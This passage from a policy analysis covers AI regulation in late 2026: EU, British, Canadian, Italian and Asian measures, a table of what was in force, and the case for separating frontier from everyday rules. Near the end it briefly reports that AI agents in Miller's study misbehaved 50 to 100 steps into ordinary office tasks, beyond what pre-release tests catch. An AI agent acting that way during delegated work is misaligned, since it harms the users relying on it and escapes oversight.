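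The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American midterm elections in November. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen thought working with Congress would create a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A friendlier Congress may pass American safety laws, but it can do less to secure a global pact because the president still conducts foreign policy.

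On 30 November, the day Burnham spoke of a tipping point, von der Leyen received the plan for industrial AI. It contains ten proposals and gives priority to six fields: health care, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. Each proposal has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next twelve months. IO+ reported that the Commission had planned to publish it in March 2027 but brought it forward because AI was developing so quickly.

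Rapid progress thus became a reason both to slow frontier development and to speed up adoption. The two positions are consistent if the danger comes mainly from the companies training the most powerful models, and the benefits come mainly from the hospitals and factories using them. The EU also kept the postponed start date of December 2027 for its duties on high-risk systems. In November the Commission was still preparing for that date, and asked for comments on a form that some users of these systems will have to fill in to assess the effects on people's rights.

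### Canada's stability board

The European open letter also asked the EU to back the Technology Stability Board that Mark Carney had proposed, which suggests that EU leaders had not yet done so. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That body monitors the global financial system and recommends rules, but its members decide whether to adopt them. If Carney has something similar in mind, a technology board could warn governments about an incident like the one at Hugging Face and suggest common standards, but it could not make OpenAI change how it tests its agents.

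The board could complement Burnham's compact, because governments would need someone to monitor whether developers kept to it. But it would not fill the gap that AIDA left in Canada, where the government has proposed no new duties aimed at general-purpose models.

### What was in force by early December

The table separates measures that already applied from plans. It includes Japan's outline and South Korea's bill for comparison.

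| Measure | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Frontier and other general models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Frontier | Sent under existing powers |
| Postponement of the EU's high-risk duties | Everyday AI | In force since July 2026 |
| Italian criminal penalties over missing safeguards | High-risk AI | In force since 30 September 2026 |
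| More money for AISI | Frontier | Announced in the Budget |
| British cyber bill and its AI clause | Operators, and developers in some cases | Before Parliament |
| South Korean bill on models that threaten national security | Frontier | Introduced in August 2026 |
| EU Kids Act | Chatbots, AI companions and online platforms | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| Japan's binding duties | Frontier | Government outline; bill expected in 2027 |
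| British AI Safety and Security Bill | Mainly frontier | Recommended by MPs |
| EU plan for industrial AI | Everyday AI | Plan for the Commission to develop |
| Manchester Compact, Technology Stability Board, EU's global pact | Frontier | Diplomatic proposals |

The strongest frontier rules in the table come from a law the EU passed in 2024, before the growth turn. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to use that law, but no ally had yet brought a new duty on frontier developers into force in response. Legislation takes time, though, and the Hugging Face attack was less than five months old.

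### A return to safety first, or a split?

In the autumn of 2026, Burnham and von der Leyen moved back towards the safety-first posture for frontier models, but not for AI in general. By early December no ally had restored the original date of a postponed duty or revived a dropped law. The EU's high-risk duties were still postponed by sixteen months, Canada had not revived AIDA, and Britain had no frontier bill.

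"Split" is therefore a better description than "return", because frontier models are becoming a security matter while most everyday AI stays lightly regulated. The incidents widened a split that already existed. The EU had delayed other AI duties but not those for frontier models, and Britain had given AISI a security remit in February 2025.

Rules on chatbots and child safety are an exception to the turn toward growth. The proposed EU Kids Act would require providers to design chatbots and AI companions to be safe for children, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026). The proposal resembles Britain's new powers over chatbots and the EU's ban on AI tools for making sexual images without consent. Governments were willing to regulate everyday AI when the harm was visible and the public sympathized with the victims, but job applicants rejected by biased software had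 less political support.

Italy is a more awkward exception because it made its sanctions harsher while the EU was postponing the rules they enforce. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that since 30 September, Italy has had criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk systems. The EU's duties for these systems do not start until December 2027, so prosecutors may find few cases before then.

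There is a reasonable case for the split. A model that helps someone attack a power grid can do far more damage than poor hiring software, so a country that wants both growth and safety might sensibly concentrate its rules on a few large developers. Kyle made roughly this argument in July 2024.

But the boundary is less clear in practice, because a hospital may use an agent built on a frontier model, which is then both a security risk and an everyday tool. The Commission wants AI in hospitals within months, but many of the duties on sellers and users of high-risk systems will not apply for at least another year. The frontier developer must assess its model but may know little about the systems the hospital connects it to. Miller's agents misbehaved 50 to 100 steps into ordinary office tasks, where a test before release might have missed the problem.

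Treating frontier AI as a security matter also affects who makes the rules. British ministers asked for a broad power late in the passage of a cybersecurity bill and left its details to regulations. That helped them act within a week of Narayan's speech, but it also meant that Parliament was voting on a power over AI developers when the minister could not readily say what it would cover. Mondaq noted that the changes gave more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it.
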